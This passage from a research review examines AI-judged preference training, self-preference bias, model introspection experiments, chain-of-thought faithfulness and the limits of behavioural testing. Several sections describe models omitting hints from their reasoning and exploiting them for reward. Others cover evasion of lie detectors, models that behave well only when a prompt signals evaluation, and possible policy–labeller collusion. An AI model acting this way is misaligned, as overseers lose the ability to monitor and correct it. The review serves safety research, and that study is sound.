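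Self-preference bias is hard to tell from good judgement. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of quality before they can call the preference a bias.

Recent results disagree about the cause. One hypothesis is that judges prefer familiar text, meaning text they assign a high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that were equally familiar to it. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. On the programming problems, it reached 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its own. Familiarity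 therefore does not fully explain the bias, and detailed rubrics do not remove it.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues by having models judge selections instead of free text. Self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. However, labels that named the judge or another model as the author did bias the scores. Together, the two studies suggest that the bias depends mainly on whether the judge identifies the text as its own, either from the style or from a label.

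In self-judging, both answers usually come from the policy. If the judge adds 0.5 points to everything it recognises as its own, both scores rise equally and the preference label does not change. The bias does harm if the judge gives a larger bonus to the answer that is more typical of its style. Training then makes typical answers more common, even if an unusual answer was better. The bias also matters when the judge compares the policy's answer with one written by a person or another model.

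*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites evidence that self-refinement makes text more fluent and coherent but also strengthens the model's preference for its own outputs. *Reflect-RL* (2024) cautions that a reflection model trained only on good decisions may "merely flatter" the policy, so it adds examples of poor decisions to teach the reflection model to criticise as well.

### Errors that labeller and policy share

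A self-judge that doesn't favour its own outputs can still reward a mistake, because it makes the same factual error as the policy. Suppose a policy names Sydney as Australia's capital 70% of the time and Canberra 30% of the time. When the same model acts as judge, it rewards each answer with its estimated probability of being correct, which is 0.8 for Sydney and 0.2 for Canberra. With a KL weight β of 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of Sydney over Canberra by exp(0.6/0.2), or about 20. The policy then answers Sydney 98% of the time, and its average reward goes up.

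A copy of a model is especially likely to share its false beliefs, though a different model might share them too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why this matters for safety. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they give no more protection than one safeguard. Asking a model to recheck its own answer may therefore add much less protection than the number of checks suggests.

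Dung and Mai compare RLHF and RLAIF across seven general conditions in which a safety technique might fail. They judge that five apply to both methods, including the case where judging is not much easier than answering. RLAIF has one additional weakness because the policy and the labeller might collude. For instance, the policy could avoid correction if the labeller approved its misconduct. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than observed collusion. They also say they know of no demonstration that RLAIF works when the labeller is much weaker than the policy.

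Models with a common origin may also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits, which is called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues. In these experiments, researchers prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats, although the training data never mentions them. Researchers have observed the effect in several GPT models and in small open models from Alibaba and Google.

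Inspecting the data would not reveal such a trait, because each number looks harmless. The experiments used text for the student to imitate, so they are more relevant to fine-tuning on a model's revisions than to preference labels. The results may also depend on how developers train the student. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so this explanation is hard to check for the GPT models.

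*Consistency training* rewards a model for giving answers that agree with each other. It needs no judge, but it can reinforce errors in the same way. Suppose the reward for an answer in the Sydney example is the share of the model's other answers that match it. Sydney earns 0.7 and Canberra 0.3. With β still at 0.2, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer, Sydney, about 95% of the time. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) raises the same problem for behaviour that developers did not intend. A model that flatters users in most conversations can become more consistent by flattering them in every conversation.

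### Bringing in outside information

Some remedies try to make the judge less biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference on open-ended tasks by changing the style of the responses and the data used in late-stage training. *Breaking the Mirror* uses steering, which compares the judge's activations when its choices are biased with those when its choices are justified, then uses the difference to push its activations away from self-preference. The researchers separated the biased choices from the justified ones using verdicts from models that had written neither answer, so this remedy still relies on outside judges.

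Neither approach helps if the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. A judge with no preference for its own style would still reward "Sydney" as the capital of Australia if it had learned that wrong answer. Correcting the error requires information the policy lacks, which could come from a reference answer, a program that runs the code, a judge trained on different data or a person who knows the subject. Rentschler and Roberts's result with true answers for 1% of prompts suggests that a small amount can be enough.

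Human knowledge matters most where mistakes are serious and no program can check the answer. Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

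## What counts as introspection, and what tests have found

A model can grade its own answer just by reading it, as any other judge would. Knowing something about its own workings would take more than that. Suppose a model has just named Canberra as the capital of Australia. It could go on to make four kinds of statement that are easy to confuse:

- "My answer is correct and brief" assesses a text.
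- "I would also say Canberra if you asked in French" predicts behaviour.
- "I am a language model made by a certain company" repeats a fact from training.
- "Sydney was a close second while I was choosing" reports an inner state.

Only the statement about Sydney concerns what happened inside the model as it produced this answer. Even that statement could be right by luck, because the model has read that many people confuse the two cities. Researchers therefore have to find out both whether a *self-report* (a model's statement about its own behaviour or inner state) is true and where it comes from.

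### Four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: the influence runs through the model's internal processing and not through text it has already written.
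4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about the state before or while describing it, and does not merely turn the state into words.

A model that calls itself a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, meets the first criterion but not the second. It learned to say this in training and would presumably still say it if its developers had trained a different architecture on the same text. A model that infers from its own strange replies that someone has jailbroken it fails the internality criterion, because anyone reading the conversation could infer the same.

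The fourth criterion is harder to apply. Suppose researchers stimulate the part of a network that drives it to say "love", then ask the model what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as most replies to that question would, and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The model has completed the sentence without first recognising the thought. Lindsey instead asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because stimulating "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this gives only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

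### Privileged access

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, set a less demanding standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. They reject a model's account of its own "creative" writing process, but accept as a minimal example of introspection a case in which a model wrote a sentence and correctly inferred from it whether its *temperature* was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token from the model's probabilities.

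Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a report can be caused by an internal state without being introspective. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake and asks whether they have a fever. The person's body caused the reading and the reading caused the answer, but anyone in the room could have given the same answer. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to reveal internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

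Here, *privileged access* means knowing something about oneself that an outside observer with the same visible evidence could not know as well. *Introspection* means a self-report that is accurate because the inner state it describes caused the report through a path inside the model. One can occur without the other. For example, a model may predict its future answers better than any observer without reporting a present state.

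| Case | Comșa and Shanahan | Lindsey | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is a transformer because it was trained to | No causal link | Not grounded | Others know it too |
| Infers its temperature from its own text | Counts, if accurate | Not internal | Others can read the text |
| Predicts its own answers better than another model can | Depends on the mechanism | Self-modelling, not introspection | Evidence of privileged access |
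| Notices a concept placed in its activations before mentioning it | Counts | Counts, with indirect evidence on the fourth criterion | Counts, unless an outsider can read the activations as cheaply |

Whether any of these cases involves conscious experience is a separate question, and Lindsey advises against strong conclusions about it from such experiments.

### When the text gives the answer away

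Song and colleagues reran the temperature example with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models. They asked each model for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and either requested a factual or "crazy" sentence or left the kind unspecified. Each model wrote its sentence at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, then reported whether its temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

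A second study compared a model's judgement of itself with other models' judgements of it. It used the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. The model that had written a sentence guessed its own temperature, and then all four models guessed it from the prompt and the sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance, and the models that had written the sentences did no better than the others.

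The dispute is mostly about definition, but the data matter too, because at chance accuracy these reports would hardly satisfy even Comșa and Shanahan's definition. Temperature is also unusually hard for a model to detect. The software applies it after the network has calculated its scores for the next token, so the setting can affect the model only through the text it generates. Failure on this test is therefore weak evidence about whether models can report states that do exist in their activations.

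Tests that use activations can have the same weakness. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that uses short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. The experimenters label each sentence according to the model's own activations, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. The model could label new sentences correctly without looking inward, because the labels also correlate with the sentences' meaning, such as whether the action was wrong, and a reader can pick that up from the examples.

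Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the ethical labels before calculating the direction in the activations that would define the categories. The new categories still depended on the model's activations but no longer on ethics. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the most common label.

They found a similar shortcut in a test of conflicting beliefs. A model that knows Paris is the capital of France reads evidence that the capital is Rome, then has to predict how strongly its layers favoured each city. When classifying the strength of the true belief into one of three categories, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A simple classifier scored 50% and 57% respectively, using only the fixed numbers that represent "France" and "Rome" before the network processes them. The models may still have used their inner states, but neither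 test can show that they did.

### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict properties of their own answers before giving them. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model continues the list with "Togo" in a separate conversation, the correct prediction is "o". The researchers did not allow written reasoning, which would have let the model write out the answer first and inspect it.

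Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour from six datasets and tested them on six others. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

Learning general patterns in the examples could explain this improvement. So the researchers trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, then compared how well the first model predicted itself (*self-prediction*) with how well the second predicted it (*cross-prediction*). Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Self-prediction was better in every pairing they tested. When they changed a trained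 model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour, although they had given it no examples of predictions about that behaviour.

The ability was narrow. Models failed to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

One likely mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model works out internally what it would answer, then extracts the second character. A person can similarly predict whether a joke will amuse them by imagining hearing it. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but they say introspection also requires *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations. Lindsey prefers to call the ability self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to states.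 Neither Singh and colleagues nor Lindsey rejects Binder and colleagues' figures. Lindsey cites a competing explanation from other work by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. Since a model is most similar to itself, it may predict its own behaviour better than other models can without any special access to its internals.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage in models not trained in self-prediction. They wrote 796 tasks of four kinds. A model had to predict a particular word of its answer, predict its choice in an ethical dilemma, identify which of five similar questions had produced an answer, or write clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word. Models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021). However, the advantage may depend on how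 the scores are compared. In the table of average scores, self-prediction gets 64.2%, which is lower than the scores of five of the ten individual models.

Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reason at length about the dilemmas before choosing. They then asked it to predict those choices immediately and, separately, to answer the dilemmas immediately. The predictions matched the reasoned choices much more closely than the immediate answers did. They conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which accounted for about 24% of the change in its answer. They suspect that this makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly. If so, asking for a prediction may have produced a better-considered answer without any self-knowledge.

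### Placing a concept in the activations

To test reports of a present state, a researcher needs to know what the state is. Lindsey solved this by creating one, a method called *concept injection*. To obtain a vector, or list of numbers, for "bread", Lindsey records a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model and may or may not have done so this time. It then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. Meanwhile, the activations at one layer change as follows:

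h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the normal activations, v is the concept vector and α is the injection strength. The conversation text stays the same. A trial counts as a success if the model coherently says that it detects a thought, names the right concept and reports the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model notices the concept only by reading the injected word in its own reply. In one failed trial, Claude began to deny any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence and only then changed its answer.

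Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The model usually failed to detect weak injections, while strong ones caused it to focus excessively on the concept or produce garbled text.

Lindsey tested several simpler explanations for the model's reports of injected concepts. Injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which counts against a general bias toward "yes". The model also succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it discuss any concept it liked, which counts against the idea that it claimed detections as an excuse to talk about the concept. But without the explanation in the prompt, when Lindsey asked only whether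 the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had noticed the concept.

In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked afterwards, the model usually said the word was an accident. It more often claimed to have meant the word if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" while it read the sentence. Injecting the vector after the forced reply had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, which Lindsey could alter to mislead it. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network, which suggests a different mechanism from the one behind detection.

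### Noticing without identifying

A success in Lindsey's experiment requires both detecting an injection and naming the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured these separately in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7%. They named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9%, respectively. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so either model could still have a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

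The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended towards concrete and pleasant things. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct guesses came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at one of the later layers tested.

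The most revealing variation stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names therefore seem to come largely from the vector still pushing the model towards a word as it writes, much like "love" in Lindsey's example. The evidence for meeting the fourth criterion is stronger for detection than for identification.

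A tendency to agree could also explain some of the apparent detection. At many layers, injected models answered yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. Even there, at one setting, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were below the rate for the real question, so some detection remains after allowing for agreement, but the raw figure overstates it.

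### Anomaly detection or self-knowledge?

In Lindsey's experiment, every injection alters the model's activations and also makes its state unusual, so a model that correctly answers "yes" could be detecting either one. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a condition they call "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but the experimenters don't alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had produced very few false alarms in ordinary trials, often reported injections in these trials.

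That might be a reasonable answer when the only other choice is that nothing happened, so the researchers added a third option: someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma 3 27B, which also largely reproduced Lindsey's result, failed as well. The models' reports seem to reflect a general sense that something is odd. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models cannot introspect, since a system could monitor its own states well without knowing what had caused them.

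Singh and colleagues' second objection would apply even if the models had passed. Every task a language model performs uses its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its own representation of the review's tone, but nobody calls this introspection. A line of code that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large would also detect many injections. They argue that showing introspection in the strong sense requires evidence about the mechanism.

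In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced one such mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They describe it in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that an analysis tool extracts from the network. In the later layers, features called *gates* promote the answer "No" and are active by default. In earlier layers, a very large number of *evidence carriers* respond to injections, each along its own directions, and suppress the gates so that the model can answer "Yes". When the researchers restored the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

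Detection involves more than a push towards "yes". For pairs of concepts that the model detected well, pushing the activations one way along a line and pushing them the opposite way both triggered a detection in 23.3% of cases. If a single direction controlled the answer, at most one of those pushes should work.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labour in three smaller models. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and read the answer from the model's first output scores, so they didn't need another model to grade it. Average accuracy across six ways of labelling the positions was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for choosing a position at random. These figures overstate typical performance because the researchers kept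 the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama also raised many false alarms. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

The researchers identified 32 attention heads (components that move information between positions) that influence whether a model reports any position. One or two heads in a later layer influence which position it names. The researchers fed the 32 heads activity from an injection at one position, and fed the later heads activity from an injection at another. The models named the later heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the 32 heads' position in 3% to 5%.

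Zou and colleagues count detecting an internally caused change as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its state as a state (a second-order representation). This part of their disagreement is about the definition, since both findings fit a model that detects anomalies. Mechanistic work could narrow the disagreement only if researchers agreed on what a second-order representation would look like inside a network.

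*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) gives another reason to be careful in interpreting success. The researchers altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish its weights at every stage of training, which sentence it was. The pretrained model answered correctly 89.6% of the time with a strong injection at the first layer, but only 37.7% with the same relative strength at a slightly later layer. A simple classifier that read the activations reached 99.1%. At the same setting, it identified the sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network with random weights, where chance is 11.1%.

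The location of an injection therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model may be able to report it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The result also shows how much Song and colleagues' definition depends on what the third party is allowed to see. An observer could not locate the injection from the text alone, because the text does not change, but could use the activations and 288 labelled examples to train a classifier that needs little compute and is more accurate than the model's own report.

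### What preference training adds and hides

Most of these experiments used finished models, so they don't show which stage of training produced the ability. Lindsey did test some models that had only been pretrained. They reported injections fairly often, but no more often when there was one than when there wasn't. Macar and colleagues found the same in the pretrained Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without.

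They then tested OLMo 3.1 32B at its published training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. It first could after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned earlier versions themselves, mostly starting from the supervised one and using 5,000 pairs. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points. A negative number means the model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one.

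| Training | Difference |
|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | +14.4 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two answers, with a KL penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO directly on the pretrained model | +8.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Imitating the preferred answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

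Training models to imitate good answers did not help, even with a KL penalty, but training them on which of two answers is better did help, as long as the preferences consistently favored the better answer. The subject of the pairs mattered little, since leaving out any one category of data preserved the effect and training on any single category produced it to some extent.

Preference training plausibly teaches the model to answer "no" reliably when nothing has been injected. A "yes" is uninformative if the model gives it almost half the time whether or not there was an injection. The gates' tendency to turn off during an injection is much weaker in the pretrained Gemma, which is consistent with this reading. Macar and colleagues take this to suggest that later training creates the gating mechanism rather than just revealing an existing one.

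Later training can also hide the ability. Refusals depend largely on one direction in a model's activations. When Macar and colleagues removed that direction from Gemma, detection at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or inner states as part of learning to refuse, and that they therefore deny real detections too.

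Lederman and Mahowald found signs of something similar in trials where their models denied an injection. The middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in trials without an injection, before later layers suppressed this signal. They did not test whether preference training had caused this. In Lindsey's comparison, versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals sometimes raised many false alarms, but a few, including those of Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 3, detected injections at rates well above their false-alarm rates.

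Other abilities need no preference training. Rubin and colleagues got their 89.6% result from a model without any, though their task did not let the model answer that nothing had happened. They note that the task therefore does not directly test the yes-or-no detection result. Naphade and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain prompts with assigned words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question that was not in its training. But they restricted its replies to the 50 words used as labels, so it may only have learned to associate each prompt with a word.

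The OLMo result is notable for RLAIF because it shows that training on preference labels can change how reliably a model reports an injection, even when the labels only compare ordinary answers and don't concern inner states. Macar and colleagues did not compare labels from people with labels from a model, so it is unknown whether the source of the labels matters.

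## Why grading outputs does not settle what is inside

Preference labels on ordinary answers changed how reliably OLMo reported an injected concept, although no labeller measured anything inside the model. Rewards can therefore affect inner states. But a short argument suggests that they cannot select one inner state over another:

1. A preference label depends only on the text that the labeller reads.
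2. Two models that give the same answers to the training prompts, with the same probabilities, therefore earn the same reward.
3. Two such models can differ inside.

If all three statements are true, the reward does not determine the inner state. None of them depends on who the labeller is, so the argument applies to RLAIF as much as to RLHF.

Suppose a user asks two models when a certain bridge opened, and both reply "In 1932. I am sure." Researchers read each model's confidence from its activations and get 0.95 for one and 0.55 for the other. A labeller, human or AI, who does not know the date gives both replies the same score. If that labeller prefers "I am sure" to "I think", training pushes both models towards saying "I am sure".

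Looking up the date would not distinguish the models on this question, because both gave the same one, but checking their answers to many questions would. If the readings are accurate, the confident model is right about 95% of the time when it expresses certainty, and the unsure model about 55%. Some scoring rules use this difference, but they require the correct answers.

Self-judging is a partial exception. If the policy judges its own replies while it trains, the verdict depends on its weights as well as the text, so the confident model and the unsure one could get different rewards for identical replies. With a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, identical replies still get identical rewards. But even the policy's own verdict is an output, and nobody compares it with the model's internal confidence. The unsure model can get as much reward as the confident one by approving everything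 it writes.

### Grading the written reasoning

One reply is that the labeller could read the model's chain of thought as well as its answer. The unsure model might write "1932 or perhaps 1937" before it answers, and the labeller could then give "I am sure" a lower grade. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer, a property researchers call *faithfulness*.

To test faithfulness, researchers commonly ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. With this test, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

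Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. The rates also varied by type of hint, and were only 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with a suggested answer.

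Reading the reasoning gives a labeller more evidence. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models recognising the hint's influence and then suppressing it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that final answers are short and rarely explain how the model reached them.

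These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, some classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than expected by chance. The hint test also covers only one influence on the answer, the hint that the researchers inserted. A model that mentions the hint may still leave out other things that affected its answer.

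Other researchers alter a model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) cites studies in which the answer often stayed the same, so the visible steps may not have produced it. Earlier work on Claude found that the effect of these changes varied considerably by task.

Whether a model mentions an influence can also depend on whether that influence looks harmful or helpful. Young describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A labeller who read those chains of thought would learn almost nothing about the helpful hints.

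Training on final answers does not reliably make a model's stated reasoning faithful. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that such training improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. In settings where reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Developers could reward the reasoning directly, but that would reward reasoning that reads well to the labeller, which a model can write regardless of what drove its answer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

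Grading a chain of thought distinguishes some models that would score the same on their answers alone. But the label still depends only on text, so it does not settle what is inside the model.

### Giving the labeller activations

A more direct reply is to base the reward on activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B. They used *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations. The method works in four steps:

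1. One probe finds factual claims in the policy's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the policy must decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a suitable reply.
3. Further probes estimate whether the retraction or correction resolves the problem.
4. Reinforcement learning uses that estimate as the main part of the reward.

The researchers trained the probes on verdicts from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could check claims by searching the web. Once the probes were trained, grading a reply with them cost about a ninetieth as much as with Gemini. When the probes also ran during use and the system chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, it made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the reduction came from the corrections and their effect on the text that followed. The policy's own improvement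 accounted for 10 of the 58 percentage points.

This looks like a reward for an inner state, but the activations do not belong to the policy in training. During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the policy's text, and the probes read that copy. The reward from the probe is therefore

r(x, y) = q(h_base(x, y))

where h_base(x, y) stands for the frozen model's activations as it reads the prompt x and the reply y, and q is the probe's estimate. The formula contains nothing about the policy except its text, so the argument still applies.

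Developers could instead run the probe on the policy's own activations, so that the label depends on more than text. The argument from identical outputs would then no longer apply, but training could raise the reward by changing the state that the probe is supposed to measure, or by changing only the activations that the probe reads. The detector's quality matters even when it only helps the labeller. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that whether training led to honesty or evasion depended on how many lies the detector caught and on the training algorithm.

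### Testing in more situations

Models that score the same on one set of prompts may score differently on a larger one. If a model misbehaves in 1% of situations and testers draw situations at random, it has a 13% chance of passing 200 tests in a row (0.99²⁰⁰). With 1,000 tests, the chance falls to about 0.004%. Testing more prompts is a very effective way to find such differences, as long as the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

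*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops that assumption. The policy is π(a | h, z), where a is the model's action, h is the conversation so far, and z is any clue about whether a test is under way, such as the style of the prompt. If every test contains the clue, even a thousand tests show only how the model acts when the clue is present. The tests identify a set of models that all behave well under testing, but they cannot show which of these models the developer has.

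A model's behaviour may depend on z without any strategy, because the model has learned habits that fit test-like prompts and fail on others. Santos-Grueiro points out that during the tests, such a model looks the same as one that behaves well only to pass. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model, which then complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but not when it conveyed the same purpose indirectly. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is in models that companies release.

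Developers can also learn more from their existing prompts by grading answers in groups. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard training scores each answer by itself. If a model agrees with whatever the user believes, every conversation can look reasonable alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares conversations. The paper proposes scoring several answers together, for example giving 0 if two answers to the same question agree and −1 if they conflict.

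In the bridge example, a labeller could add a conversation in which the user insists that the year was 1937. If the unsure model gives way and the confident model does not, the labeller can tell them apart by looking at both conversations together. This is indirect evidence about confidence, since a model might also give way out of politeness or hold firm out of stubbornness. Two models that respond alike to every group of prompts would still get the same grades.

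### How much can two models differ inside?

The remaining reply is that models which behave alike may have to be alike. There is a theorem in its favour. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that compute the probability of a next token y after the text x as

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the vector that the network's last layer produces for the text x, g(y) is a vector for the token y, and the dot is their inner product. Most language models have this form. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities for every text and token, and their vectors are varied enough to span the available space, then one model's f is a linear transformation of the other's, so their last layers hold the same information in different coordinates.

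No training run or test can establish exact agreement on every possible text, and the result does not hold when agreement is only close. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by building a second model from the first. They shuffle the token vectors and move each text's vector so that it stays equally close to its most likely token. Both models then give the same token the highest probability for each text but assign different probabilities to the other tokens. Lengthening the token vectors makes those other tokens less and less probable, so the KL divergence between the two models shrinks towards zero, but the texts remain arranged differently inside the two models. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar last layers in ordinary image classifiers that performed about equally well.

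In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, ask how close is close enough. They use a stricter measure of distance, the average squared difference between the models' *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Two models with similar logits must have similar last layers. A small KL divergence guarantees similar logits only in a weak sense. If neither model ever gives a token a probability below τ, then

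squared logit distance ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared distance of more than 23,000, so the bound rules out very little.

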